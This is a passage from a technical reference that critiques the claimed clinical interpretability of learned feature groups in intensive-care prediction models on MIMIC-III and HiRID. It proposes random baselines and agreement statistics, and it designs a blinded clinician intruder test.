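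| Untrained weights | Draw new random weights many times and cluster them with the same settings | The clustering creates the pattern by itself |
| Shuffled outcomes | Give each patient's record the outcome of another patient, then train | The groups reflect the records or the training procedure, but not the task |
| Random groups | Shuffle the features among groups of the same sizes and keep these groups fixed | Any division would predict equally well |
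| Frozen embedding weights | Train everything except the embedding weights | Accurate predictions do not require learned embeddings |

The first control should be to compare the starting and final groups, because this takes little extra work. The adjusted Rand index between them shows how much the groups changed, and the index between seeds shows whether different starts lead to similar results. An index of 1 between start and end, together with values near 0 between seeds, would mean that the groups are random, so there would be no point in asking a doctor to interpret them. Each seed should also get different k-means++ centres, because runs that all start from the same expert-defined groups may agree only for that reason.

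**Untrained weights.** Clustering a few hundred vectors takes little time, so a study can easily repeat it 999 times. Every later analysis of the learned groups, such as their agreement with medical categories, should also run on these groupings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a standard formula for the comparison. If $B$ is the number of random repetitions and $b$ is how many of them score at least as high as the real result, then

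$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}\,.$$

With 999 repetitions the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and with 19 it is 0.05.

Training could change the groups for reasons unrelated to mortality or circulatory failure. For example, rarely measured features may develop similar bias vectors simply because so many of their values are missing. Training on shuffled outcomes tests for this, because shuffling preserves patterns in the features but removes their link to the outcomes. If similar groups still appear, they may describe the data, but they can no longer be called task-relevant. For tasks with a prediction at every time step, it is best to swap whole sequences of outcomes between patients with stays of similar length.

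Random groups of the same sizes as the learned groups are the most important control for claims about accuracy. The sizes should match because one of the published groupings has three single features and two very large groups, which is quite different from five equal groups. The learned groups should also be fixed from the start in a new model, so that the models with learned and random groups have equally long to adapt. All versions should get the same number of attempts to find good settings, and those settings should be chosen using validation patients.

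Training with 19 random groupings would take a manageable amount of time. At the average training times that Sergeev and colleagues report, it would take about 30 hours for HiRID mortality and about 96 hours with the soft GMM for circulatory failure. The learned groups would have to beat all 19 to reach a p-value of 0.05.

**Frozen embedding weights.** If a model predicts just as well with its embedding weights frozen at random values, the task gives them little need to become meaningful. A milder version would let the weights move only a short distance from their starting values, as Korznikov and colleagues did. If accuracy clearly falls, ordinary training must have stored something useful in the weights, although this may not show in the distances between them.

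Three runs per model are too few to reliably detect differences this small. With a standard deviation of 0.006, detecting a difference of 0.01 in AUPRC with 80% power takes about 7 runs per model for a single comparison, or about 13 with a correction for 20 comparisons. Organ systems and the best learned groups differ by only 0.003 on circulatory failure, and confirming that would take dozens of runs.

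## Comparing learned groups with expert medical categories

Sergeev and colleagues use a plot for one model to show that their learned groups differ from the expert-defined ones, but they do not measure the difference. The scores in this section are this reference's own calculations from their published lists, using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

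### Where the expert lists come from

Kuznetsova and colleagues based both expert schemes, organ systems and measurement types, on the datasets' metadata, which record each variable's organ and type of value. They mention a physician's check only for the organ systems.

The organ-system scheme for HiRID has no group for hormones or digestion, so features of these kinds are in other groups. Thyroid hormones and the enzyme amylase are under circulation, and insulin is under blood. Lipase, which doctors measure alongside amylase to detect an inflamed pancreas, is also under blood, while amylase from a wound drain is under lungs. Tube feeding is under the immune system, and intravenous feeding is under kidneys.

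Some placements separate measurements from the same sample. A blood-gas analysis shows how acidic the blood is and whether the lungs or the metabolism is responsible. The scheme puts its pH under kidneys, its carbon dioxide under lungs and its base excess under blood. Each choice is defensible (the kidneys regulate pH, for example), but a doctor would read the three values together.

The measurement-type scheme also has problems. Each variable should have only one group, but the scheme lists central venous pressure and intracranial pressure as both monitored and observed, and exhaled carbon dioxide as both monitored and derived. It counts several ventilator settings as monitored values, although staff choose them.

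A learned grouping could therefore disagree with the expert lists and still be sensible. For example, a method would score lower for grouping amylase with lipase. The lists are most useful as a rough test, because a grouping that reflects any conventional medical knowledge should agree with them more often than chance.

### Agreement on MIMIC-III

The MIMIC-III mortality models are small enough to check by hand, because their 18 features form only 153 pairs. The table shows the groups from the K-means model, with each feature's organ system in brackets. GCS is the Glasgow Coma Scale, a consciousness score with three components and a total.

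| K-means group | Features | Pairs in the group | Pairs from the same organ system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | GCS eye opening (brain), GCS verbal response (brain), time (other), mean blood pressure (circulation), oxygen saturation (lungs) | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | GCS motor response (brain), height (other), inspired oxygen (lungs), glucose (blood) | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | Capillary refill (circulation), GCS total (brain), diastolic blood pressure (circulation), heart rate (circulation) | 6 | 3 |
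| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | Respiratory rate, temperature, pH, systolic blood pressure and weight, each alone | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 18 features | **22** | **4** |

The organ systems contain 27 pairs: 15 for circulation, 6 for the brain, 3 for the lungs and 3 for "other". If the two groupings were unrelated, they would share 22 × 27 / 153 = 3.88 pairs on average. They actually share 4, so

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{4 - 3.88}{\tfrac12(22 + 27) - 3.88} = \frac{0.12}{20.62} \approx 0.01 .$$

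The same calculation gives the other scores. Each ± figure is the standard deviation of the number of shared pairs when the features are shuffled at random among groups of the same sizes.

| Groupings compared | Shared pairs | Expected by chance | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means and organ system | 4 | 3.9 ± 1.7 | 0.01 |
| K-means and measurement type | 4 | 6.0 ± 2.0 | −0.08 |
| Fuzzy K-means and organ system | 6 | 4.9 ± 1.9 | 0.05 |
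| Fuzzy K-means and measurement type | 8 | 7.7 ± 2.3 | 0.01 |
| K-means and fuzzy K-means | 6 | 4.0 ± 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Organ system and measurement type | 22 | 7.4 ± 2.1 | 0.54 |

None of the learned groupings agrees with an expert scheme more than random groups would. The two expert schemes agree with each other far more than chance, so the test can detect shared medical content even with only 18 features. The sizes of the learned groups do not explain the low scores either. Groups of the same sizes as the K-means model's could have reached an ARI of 0.73 with the organ systems.

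The result also doesn't depend on debatable details of the expert lists. Moving pH from the kidney group to the lung group changes the organ-system scores to −0.01 for K-means and 0.06 for fuzzy K-means. Kuznetsova and colleagues' own lists omit time, height and weight, which Sergeev and colleagues put under "other". Without these three features, all four scores comparing learned and expert-defined groups lie between −0.07 and 0.10.

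The learned groups differ from medical intuition in how they treat blood pressure, for example. Mean pressure is roughly a weighted average of systolic and diastolic pressure, yet both models put each of the three measures in a different group. Sergeev and colleagues find such splits surprising and suggest that spreading related variables across groups may let each group capture how different organ systems interact in a particular condition.

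That is possible, but the split needs no medical explanation, because random groups would often separate the three pressures too. They would do so 61% of the time with the K-means model's group sizes and 55% of the time with the fuzzy K-means model's.

### What the HiRID groups contain

MIMIC-III has so few features that a comparison on it can detect only fairly strong agreement. HiRID, with 231 features, allows a more sensitive test. The published lists include 197 of these, possibly because the total counts some categorical features several times.

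The soft GMM for circulatory failure puts the laboratory values creatine kinase, creatine kinase-MB and alkaline phosphatase each in its own group. The other 194 features fall into two groups of 73 and 121. The larger group includes heart rate, norepinephrine, chemotherapy, drugs for Parkinson's disease and the iron-storage protein ferritin.

The K-means model for mortality has five groups of 30 to 62 features, and each group contains features from at least six of the seven organ systems. The fuzzy K-means model for the same task has groups of 114, 55, 25 and 3 features. The smallest group consists of cardiac output, a ventilator pressure setting and what appears to be the volume of salt solution given.

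Sergeev and colleagues acknowledge that the large groups are hard to interpret and suggest that they allowed too few groups for so many features. This could explain why the groups are large, but not why their contents are so mixed. If the method had merged whole organ systems, most circulatory features would be in the same group. Instead, each large group looks like a random sample of the whole list, with circulatory features making up 30% of the soft GMM's group of 73 and 27% of its group of 121, compared with 29% of all listed features.

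The ARI confirms this impression:

| Groupings compared | Shared pairs | Expected by chance | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft GMM (circulatory failure) and organ system | 1,716 | 1,768 ± 37 | −0.01 |
| K-means (mortality) and organ system | 704 | 737 ± 25 | −0.01 |
| Fuzzy K-means (mortality) and organ system | 1,571 | 1,471 ± 45 | 0.02 |
| K-means and fuzzy K-means (both mortality) | 1,761 | 1,758 ± 42 | 0.00 |
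| Organ system and measurement type | 1,405 | 1,111 ± 34 | 0.08 |

Against measurement type, the three learned groupings score between −0.01 and 0. These calculations count the three features with two measurement types as monitored.

The ARI alone can mislead, as the last row of the table shows. On HiRID, the two expert schemes score only 0.08 against each other, although both are medically sensible. Learned groups could therefore score low against one scheme and still be organized in another medically sensible way. But with 197 features, even 0.08 is more than eight standard deviations above chance, so the test would detect a weak relationship.

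Only the fuzzy K-means model comes close to showing better-than-chance agreement with the expert categories. Its agreement is about two standard deviations above chance, partly because its group of 25 features contains 8 of the 27 nervous-system features, where chance would give 3.4. Those 8 include propofol, opiates, barbiturates and a sedation score. However, an excess of this size is not surprising among so many comparisons. This model also performed best when its centres started from expert-defined groups, so the agreement may be left over from those starting groups.

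For the circulatory-failure model, a grouping suited to the task might put the features that define the event together. The soft GMM instead separates them as the organ-system scheme does, with arterial lactate in the group of 73 and mean arterial pressure and norepinephrine in the group of 121. This is only weak evidence against the method, because three features placed at random would all fall in the same one of these large groups only about 28% of the time.

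### New structure or no structure

Sergeev and colleagues believe the learned groups differ from the expert schemes because they reflect new structure relevant to the task, and there is some medical support for this view. Shock involves the heart, the blood, the kidneys and several kinds of drug, so groups that help to predict death could reasonably combine variables from several organ systems.

Random groups would match the expert schemes just as poorly, so low agreement with experts cannot show whether the learned groups are a discovery or noise. Other comparisons can help separate the two, because real structure should reappear under conditions in which noise would not.

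If mortality depends on a hidden structure among the features, models trained to predict mortality should learn similar groups. However, the two HiRID mortality models share 1,761 pairs, almost exactly the 1,758 expected by chance. As on MIMIC-III, this contradicts the claim that models for the same task tend to learn related groups, at least for the groups as a whole. The K-means mortality model and the soft GMM for circulatory failure, which were trained for different tasks, are equally unrelated, with 2,116 shared pairs and 2,112 expected. There is no sign that sharing a task makes groupings more alike.

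The two mortality models use different clustering algorithms and settings, so this comparison is not an exact replication. Each algorithm might reveal a different part of a real structure. The comparison between seeds proposed earlier would remove this objection, and nearly 200 features would be enough to detect even slight agreement.

Sergeev and colleagues tested their models only on patients from the dataset used for training. They suggest that the method could show how feature groups differ between hospitals and so help explain why models lose accuracy elsewhere. But unless the groups are stable within one hospital, researchers could mistake random variation for a difference between hospitals. To get a baseline, researchers could split one hospital's patients in half, train a model on each half and measure how well the two models' groups agree.

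The groups could also be compared with known physiological relationships that do not depend on organ categories. For example, HiRID records nine treatments that supply something the laboratory also measures: potassium, sodium, magnesium, calcium, phosphate, bicarbonate, glucose, red blood cells (measured as haemoglobin) and platelets. Each treatment directly changes the matching laboratory value, and clinicians often give the treatment in response to that value.

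The K-means mortality model puts four of these nine treatments in the same group as the matching laboratory value, compared with 1.9 expected by chance. The fuzzy K-means model matches six, compared with 3.8 expected, and the soft GMM matches four, compared with 4.6 expected. The total of 14, compared with about 10 expected, is slightly encouraging but well within the range of chance. A longer list of such pairs, chosen by doctors before they see the groups, would be a better test.

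The evidence suggests that most of the published groups contain little or no reproducible structure, which fits the earlier finding that some groups never changed from their random start. But it does not rule out that a few small groups are meaningful, or that the method would find stable groups with other settings.

### Embeddings that do reflect medical categories

Learned embeddings can reflect medical categories when researchers train them differently. Choi, Chiu and Sontag (2016), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Representations of Medical Concepts*, trained embeddings on the insurance claims of about four million Americans. They adapted word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that appear near the same words. They replaced sentences with all the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests in one patient's record during a given period. They removed duplicates and shuffled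 the order, since the sequence within a period may not matter. Without these changes, the method did not produce sensible embeddings.

To test embeddings against a medical taxonomy, they used the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large American thesaurus that assigns each concept a type, such as "disease or syndrome". For each concept $v$ of type $T$, they looked at its 40 nearest neighbours and calculated

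$$\sum_{i=1}^{40} \frac{\mathbb{1}[\,v(i) \text{ has type } T\,]}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $v(i)$ is the $i$th nearest neighbour. A closer neighbour of the right type counts more. The score for a type is the average over all its concepts, and the highest possible score is about 11.1.

They used this measure to compare embeddings that other researchers had trained on 348,566 abstracts from medical journals with embeddings of their own, based on 20 million clinical notes from Stanford:

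| Type of concept | Journal abstracts | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacologic substance | 6.74 | 2.95 |
| Disease or syndrome | 5.41 | 4.28 |
| Neoplastic process (tumours) | 6.74 | 4.54 |

The journal embeddings reach about 50 to 60% of the maximum, so a drug's nearest neighbours are often other drugs. Choi and colleagues report that the embeddings from insurance claims did substantially better overall than the journal embeddings on their benchmarks.

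These scores should be compared with the score expected by chance. If a type made up a fifth of the roughly 20,000 concepts, randomly chosen neighbours would score about 2.2. The lowest score in the table may therefore reflect much less structure than the highest.

Usefully related concepts can also score low. In the embeddings from clinical notes, the four nearest neighbours of non-small-cell lung cancer are other names or forms of lung cancer. The fifth is Tarceva, a drug for treating it, which the measure counts as an error because a drug is not a tumour. Choi and colleagues distinguish this kind of medical relatedness from similarity of type and tested for both. This distinction could also help in judging feature groups. A group that contained lactate and norepinephrine would fail a test of whether its variables belong to the same organ system, but it might pass a test of relatedness.

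In *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data*, Beam, Kompa and colleagues (2020) compared their embeddings' performance with chance. The embeddings, cui2vec, cover 108,477 medical concepts and combine insurance claims from 60 million people, 20 million clinical notes and 1.7 million journal articles. To test whether two concepts of the same UMLS type have similar embeddings, they measured the similarity of 10,000 random pairs of concepts from different types. They counted a same-type pair as detected only if it was more similar than 95% of the random pairs.

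Embeddings without any medical content would detect about 5% of the pairs by chance, which makes the results easy to interpret. Beam and colleagues found that cui2vec matched or exceeded earlier embeddings on nearly all their benchmarks. They also compared the embeddings' similarity scores with resident physicians' judgements of 566 concept pairs. Both tests would suit the embedding weights of an intensive-care model, using pairs of features instead of concepts.

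The evidence from laboratory tests is more mixed. In *Labrador*, Bellamy, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained two models on 100 million test results from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. Each model was trained to predict a hidden result from the other tests ordered at the same time. One model, a version of BERT, represents each result as one of ten ranges. The other, Labrador, uses exact values and extends the FT-Transformer, the design also used in the clinical model's group networks.

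In a two-dimensional map of BERT's embeddings, urine tests lay next to urine drug screens, and two related kinds of blood count overlapped. But the blood-count panel was not clearly separate from the basic metabolic panel, another common set of blood tests. In Labrador's embeddings, each test formed its own compact cluster, but Bellamy and colleagues saw no clinical meaning in the distances between clusters.

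Labrador had nevertheless learned much about which tests belong together. It could identify a hidden test among 529 possibilities almost without error. Its predictions of hidden values correlated strongly with the true values, while the same model with random weights showed no such ability. A model can therefore learn how measurements are related without the distances between its embeddings reflecting those relationships.

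Bellamy and colleagues warn that two-dimensional maps can distort the original distances, so these observations are only suggestive. The same caution applies to Sergeev and colleagues' plot, which shows their learned groups as distinct from the expert-defined ones.

### Why the training task matters

Word2vec and related methods learn from co-occurrence, which means how often two concepts appear together. Beam and colleagues explain that word2vec in effect compresses a large table of such associations. Each entry is based on the pointwise mutual information of two concepts,

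$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} ,$$

where $p(w,c)$ is the share of records that contain both concepts, and $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are the shares that contain each one. Suppose two diagnoses each appear in 10% of records. If they were unrelated, 1% of records would contain both. If 4% do, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is about 1.4.

The embeddings have to reproduce this table, which forces similar concepts together. In word2vec, the probability of seeing concept $i$ near concept $j$ depends on the product of two vectors:

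$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{\exp(\Phi_i \cdot \tilde\Phi_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\Phi_k \cdot \tilde\Phi_j)} .$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is the embedding of $i$, and $\tilde\Phi_j$ is a second vector that represents $j$ as context. Suppose that, for every other concept, two drugs are equally likely to appear alongside it. For the model to predict this correctly, the two drugs' embeddings must have the same product with every context vector. If the context vectors cover all dimensions, the two embeddings must be identical. Stretching the space would change the distances between other embeddings but keep these two identical.

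This helps with medical categories because similar concepts tend to appear in similar contexts. For example, two blood-pressure drugs appear with the same diagnoses, and patients with related cancers undergo many of the same procedures.

Training a model to predict one outcome does not push related features towards similar weights. Systolic and mean blood pressure carry much of the same information, so a mortality model may rely on one and largely ignore the other. Training is then unlikely to move the ignored feature's weights far from their random starting values, let alone towards the other feature's weights. Even if the model uses both features, their weights need not be similar, because later layers can combine features with different weights.

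A HiRID mortality model also learns from far less information, at most one yes-or-no label for each of almost 34,000 admissions. *The high-dimensional space of human diseases built from diagnosis records* (2023) applied word2vec to 547 disease groups in the records of more than 151 million patients. Those groups form 149,331 pairs, and the records show directly how often each pair occurs together. Circulatory failure provides many more labels than mortality, but they still concern a single kind of event.

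Labrador shows that learning from co-occurrence does not always produce clinically meaningful embeddings. Word2vec predicts directly from its embeddings, so the relationships have to appear in the embeddings themselves. Labrador can also store them in its ten Transformer layers, which may be why the distances between its embeddings had no visible clinical meaning. The clinical model has both disadvantages, since it learns from a single outcome and has several layers after the embedding.

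Learned groups can also match a taxonomy because of clinical and billing routines. Doctors order many laboratory tests in fixed panels, so tests may have similar embeddings because they are ordered together. Insurance claims reflect billing rules as well as disease. In intensive care, a model trained to forecast all the features, rather than one outcome, might learn weights that better reflect how the variables are related. Researchers would still need to check whether the resulting groups reflect the patients' physiology or the hospital's routines.

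## Clinicians' names for the learned groups

A learned group can make sense to a doctor without matching a medical category, so Sergeev and colleagues' claim that their groups are clinically interpretable rests mainly on the groups' names. They chose these names after training, "with the help of a medical doctor". They do not report whether the doctor knew which model a group came from, whether a second doctor would have chosen similar names, or how the doctor would have named random groups.

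### The published labels

Six of the published groupings have labels that one can assess. The seventh, for decompensation, puts all features in one group. This reference's own count sorts the 35 labelled groups by what their labels claim:

| Model | Groups | One feature only | Label admits a mixture | Several features, specific label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III mortality, K-means | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
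| MIMIC-III mortality, fuzzy K-means | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| HiRID circulatory failure, soft GMM | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| HiRID circulatory failure, fuzzy K-means | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HiRID mortality, K-means | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| HiRID mortality, fuzzy K-means | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **35** | **13** | **10** | **12** |

Only the 12 groups in the last column could be evidence that the method grouped several variables by a recognizable theme, but many of their labels fit poorly.

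In the K-means model for MIMIC-III mortality, a group called "coma status" contains two items of the Glasgow Coma Scale (eye opening and verbal response), but also time, mean blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The scale's motor item is in a group called "hypoxia status", together with height, glucose and the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Hypoxia means that the body gets too little oxygen, yet oxygen saturation, the dataset's most direct measure of it, is in the coma group. The labels would be about equally defensible if swapped, since the hypoxia group contains a coma scale item and glucose, which can cause coma when very low or very high.

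In the fuzzy K-means model for the same task, diastolic blood pressure and glucose form a group called "septic shock". Sergeev and colleagues explain that low diastolic pressure and high glucose could be signs of septic shock. That is true, but both also have many other causes in intensive care.

Three single-feature groups in the soft GMM for circulatory failure are named after diseases. The table of groups links creatine kinase to rhabdomyolysis (the breakdown of muscle), alkaline phosphatase to biliary sepsis, and creatine kinase-MB to a heart attack. The accompanying text swaps the last two, linking creatine kinase-MB to biliary sepsis and alkaline phosphatase to a heart attack. The table is correct, because damaged heart muscle releases creatine kinase-MB and blocked bile ducts raise alkaline phosphatase. The swap is surely a slip, but the paper's results could not have revealed it,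 because none of them depends on which name belongs to which group.

The larger HiRID groups have looser labels. "Vasoactive drugs, shock" covers 62 features, including norepinephrine and vasopressin, but epinephrine and dobutamine are in a different group. Another group, labelled "severe ARDS + FVII", consists of opiates, mean airway pressure and coagulation factor VII. ARDS is acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. The label includes factor VII even though Sergeev and colleagues remark that it seems unrelated to ARDS.

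They are more cautious in their appendix than in their abstract, where they call the groups clinically interpretable without qualification, as they do in the abstract of the published version. In their list of contributions, they call the groups "interpretable by medical experts", although they mention only one doctor. In the appendix, they "do not see an obvious pattern" in some of the MIMIC-III groups and find the HiRID mortality groups hard to interpret. They also write that other variables could indicate the three named diseases, so it is not certain that the model uses the features this way.

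### Why a plausible name is weak evidence

A single variable always has a clinical meaning. Any method that put temperature in its own group, even at random, would produce an "inflammation status" group. The names of the 13 single-feature groups therefore reflect the variables' medical meaning and provide no evidence about the clustering.

Larger groups are also more likely to contain related features by chance, and a doctor can name the group after those. If five of the 18 MIMIC-III features are drawn at random, there is a 30% chance that at least two are Glasgow Coma Scale items and an 85% chance that at least two come from the same organ system, even without counting time, height and weight as a system. A doctor who is allowed to ignore the other three features can therefore usually find a theme.

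The same is true of HiRID. The fuzzy K-means model for circulatory failure has a group of ten features called "acute neurological status". Three of the ten are in the expert list for the brain: the drug nimodipine and the pH and lactate of the fluid around the brain. A random set of ten would contain three or more brain features about one time in seven. But the doctor could have chosen a theme from any of seven organ systems, and at least one system will usually supply three or more features in a random set of ten.

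The MIMIC-III K-means model may have provided an accidental test of how clinicians name random groups, because its groups never changed from their random start. None of its eight labels describes a mixture, while two of the eight labels for the fuzzy K-means model, whose groups did change, begin with "mixed". Clear names therefore don't show that training shaped the groups.

Similarly, *Mining heterogeneous clinical notes by multi-modal latent topic model* gives the theme "hematological" to a list of words from hospital notes, although the most common word in the list is "pillow".

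### Finding the intruder

Topic models raise the same problem. They summarize a large collection of texts as topics, each with its own most probable words, and researchers usually name a topic by reading those words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) instead used a task with a right answer. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffled the six words, and asked people which one did not belong.

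In the list *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, most people quickly pick out *apple*. In *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, they can only guess, and a random guess is right one time in six. The score of topic $k$, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}[\,i_{k,s} = \omega_k\,],$$

where $S$ is the number of people, $i_{k,s}$ is the word that person $s$ chose and $\omega_k$ is the intruder.

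Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight online workers judged each list. The kind of model that usually predicted unseen text best had the least coherent topics, and better prediction generally went with lower precision. Sergeev and colleagues chose their models by prediction quality, so their feature groups may also lack coherence.

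One topic contained the words *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight workers chose *taxis* as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. Many clinicians would probably make a similar mistake with the "coma status" group by choosing time as the intruder.

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers began to use automated scores, mostly based on how often a topic's words occur together. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers on newer topic models and found that none had systematically tested its topics on people. They then compared three models using both methods. One model was clearly best on the standard automated score and also did best at the intrusion task, but people who rated how related the words were preferred an older model. About a fifth of the differences that even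 the best automated score counted as significant did not appear in human judgements. Doogan and Buntine, in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, also question how informative such scores are for specialized collections.

The intrusion task has weaknesses too. One newspaper topic in Hoyle and colleagues' study included *bedroom, bath, taxes* and *broker*. These words come from property listings, so the topic described a real type of article, but only 23% of people found the intruder. Similarly, a group of variables could fail the test because it reflects a real pattern in patients that doctors do not recognize. The failure would count against a claim that clinicians can interpret the group, but it would not prove that the group is meaningless.

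The result also depends on who takes the test. People who knew the words in a topic about fungi rated it 2.6 out of 3, compared with 2.1 for those who didn't. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) questions whether a topic has a single, objective degree of coherence. Intensive-care clinicians should therefore rate the feature groups, and a study should publish their individual answers as well as the average.

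### Names for random sets

Unlike the intrusion task, which involves no naming, another approach asks for names but includes sets that have no common theme. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2024) did this with genes. Biologists often have to name the shared function of a list of genes, which is much like naming a group of clinical variables. The study gave five language models three versions of each of 100 known gene sets: the real set, one with half its genes replaced at random, and a completely random set. The models had to propose a name and a confidence between 0 and 1, and could answer that the genes were unrelated.

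GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the random sets and gave 98% of the real ones medium or high confidence. Gemini Pro and Mixtral were also good at naming real sets, but they were falsely confident about random ones. Llama 2's confidence was not significantly lower for random sets than for real ones. Hu and colleagues could discover this difference only because they tested random sets as well as real ones. All five models are now outdated, but the design is still useful.

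They also ran a standard statistical method that looks for known functions in a gene set. It found nothing significant in 85% of the random sets, but usually still found a function in the half-random ones. A name can therefore be correct for half of a group while the other half is noise. This is a particular concern for HiRID's large groups. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* examines this further by gradually adding random genes to known sets, and tests the proposed functions statistically instead of relying on the confidence a language model reports.

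These studies tested language models, and doctors may behave differently. There is some evidence that people can recognize random lists. Hoyle and colleagues included 16 artificial topics made of unrelated words in their rating task, and the raters correctly identified them as poor. But those raters could answer "not very related", and ordinary words are easier to tell apart than intensive-care variables.

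The closest medical example is *Patient Triage by Topic Modeling of Referral Letters*. Two doctors independently described 11 topics from letters about patients with bone, joint and muscle problems, then rated how similar their descriptions were. On a scale from −3 to 3, each doctor's ratings averaged 2, and the study concluded that the topics were highly interpretable.

Two independent doctors are a clear improvement on one, but their similarity ratings were generous. For one topic, the first doctor described worn joints with reduced activity and other illnesses, while the second described heart disease with chronic lung disease and high blood pressure. One rated these descriptions moderately similar and the other slightly similar. The reported kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.73 applies to the similarity ratings, not the descriptions. For the doctors' confidence in their descriptions,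 kappa was only 0.14.

The study also had no baseline for similarity. Most of the letters seem to be about knees, so descriptions of two different topics might also have looked similar. Asking the doctors to rate some mismatched pairs would have shown how much of the similarity came from the shared subject matter.

### A blinded test for variable groups

These designs can be combined to test whether learned groups make sense to clinicians. The following version uses the HiRID mortality model with five groups.

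1. **Make the groups.** Researchers train the model 11 times with different random starts, which gives 55 learned groups and takes about 18 hours at the published training times. For each run, they also shuffle the features among groups of the same sizes, which gives 55 random groups.
2. **Write the questions.** From each group, they draw five features at random and add an intruder from another group of the same run. The intruder should be of the same measurement type as at least one of the five. Otherwise a clinician could find it merely because it is the only drug among laboratory values.
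3. **Add questions with a known answer.** Seven further questions use the expert-defined organ systems, for example five liver tests and intracranial pressure. If clinicians cannot find these intruders, the test is too hard to be informative.
4. **Ask the clinicians.** Five intensive-care doctors who had no part in building the model answer all 117 questions in random order. They know that some lists may have no theme, but not which ones. For each list, they pick the intruder, record whether the other five features share a theme, and mark any feature they do not know.
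5. **Compare the scores.** The main result is the difference in precision between learned and random groups. Researchers should fix this comparison before anyone sees the answers.

The features need full English names, because the published HiRID lists contain German abbreviations such as "ZVD" for central venous pressure. The study cannot include groups with fewer than five features, and it should report how many there were.

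With random groups, clinicians should find the intruder about one time in six, however good they are at inventing explanations, because the other features are no more related to each other than to the intruder. If clinicians find it much more often than that, the questions are faulty, because something other than the grouping reveals the intruder.

**How many groups and clinicians.** Suppose a quarter of the learned groups are coherent and the rest are no better than random. Hoyle and colleagues assumed in their own planning that people find the intruder in a coherent topic 85% of the time. The average precision would then be about one third, compared with one sixth for random groups. To detect this difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed for each kind of group is

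$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac56 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23\big]}{\big(\tfrac13 - \tfrac16\big)^2} \approx 102 .$$

But answers to the same question are not independent, since an obvious intruder is obvious to everyone. If $m$ clinicians answer each question and their answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of answers grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. In this scenario $\rho$ is about 0.4 for the learned groups, and the table assumes the same value for the random ones:

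| Clinicians | Groups of each kind | Questions per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 206 |
| 3 | 62 | 124 |
| 5 | 54 | 108 |
| 10 | 47 | 94 |
| 25 | 44 | 88 |

Adding clinicians soon stops helping, and even with an unlimited number, the study would need about 41 groups of each kind. The K-means model for MIMIC-III mortality has only three groups with more than one feature, so no number of clinicians could answer the question from that model alone. Five clinicians and 55 groups of each kind are a reasonable compromise. Hoyle and colleagues' workers took eight to nine minutes for ten lists. At that rate, 117 questions would take each clinician about an hour and 40 minutes.

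Smaller differences between topic models take more people to detect. In Hoyle and colleagues' simulations, the intrusion task needed 25 people per topic to distinguish two models that differed by only four coherent topics out of 50.

**Agreement between clinicians.** The answers about themes show whether different doctors see a theme in the same groups. Because doctors who see themes everywhere will often agree by chance, the study should report Cohen's kappa,

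$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two doctors each see a theme in 80% of the groups, they will agree on 68% by chance alone. An observed agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of 0.5. High agreement is not enough, however, because doctors may also agree about random groups, for example if all of them notice the same two blood-pressure readings. What matters is whether they see themes more often in learned groups.

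**Large groups.** A group of 60 features might combine several sensible themes, so five features drawn from it at random could look unrelated. Training with more groups would reduce this problem. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) uses another task, in which people judge whether a set of words comes from one topic or mixes two. Clinicians could judge sets of ten variables in the same way, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. This would test whether the boundaries between groups make sense to them.

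A good name should also fit features in the group that the clinician who chose it has not seen. To test this, one clinician could name a group, for example "vasoactive drugs, shock", after seeing ten of its features. A second clinician would then see only the name and two new features, one from the group and one from outside it, and choose the one that fits the name. If the groups were random, the second clinician would be right half the time, however convincing the names sounded. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from chance would take about 194 independent choices.

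## Using the groups to explain a model's predictions

A doctor who sees a high risk estimate wants to know why the model gave it to this patient. The list of feature groups can't explain that, because it is the same for every patient. The list correctly describes how the model routes its inputs until it combines the groups' outputs. After that, the sequence model can relate lactate to norepinephrine even if they came from different groups.

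Explaining a prediction requires measuring how much each group contributed to it for a given patient at a given time. Both ETH papers use attention weights as the measure.

### Attention weights over groups

A model that aggregates by attention computes a score $s_{t,k}$ for each group $k$ at time $t$. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to combine the groups' output vectors $g'_{t,k}$. In its simplest form, this is

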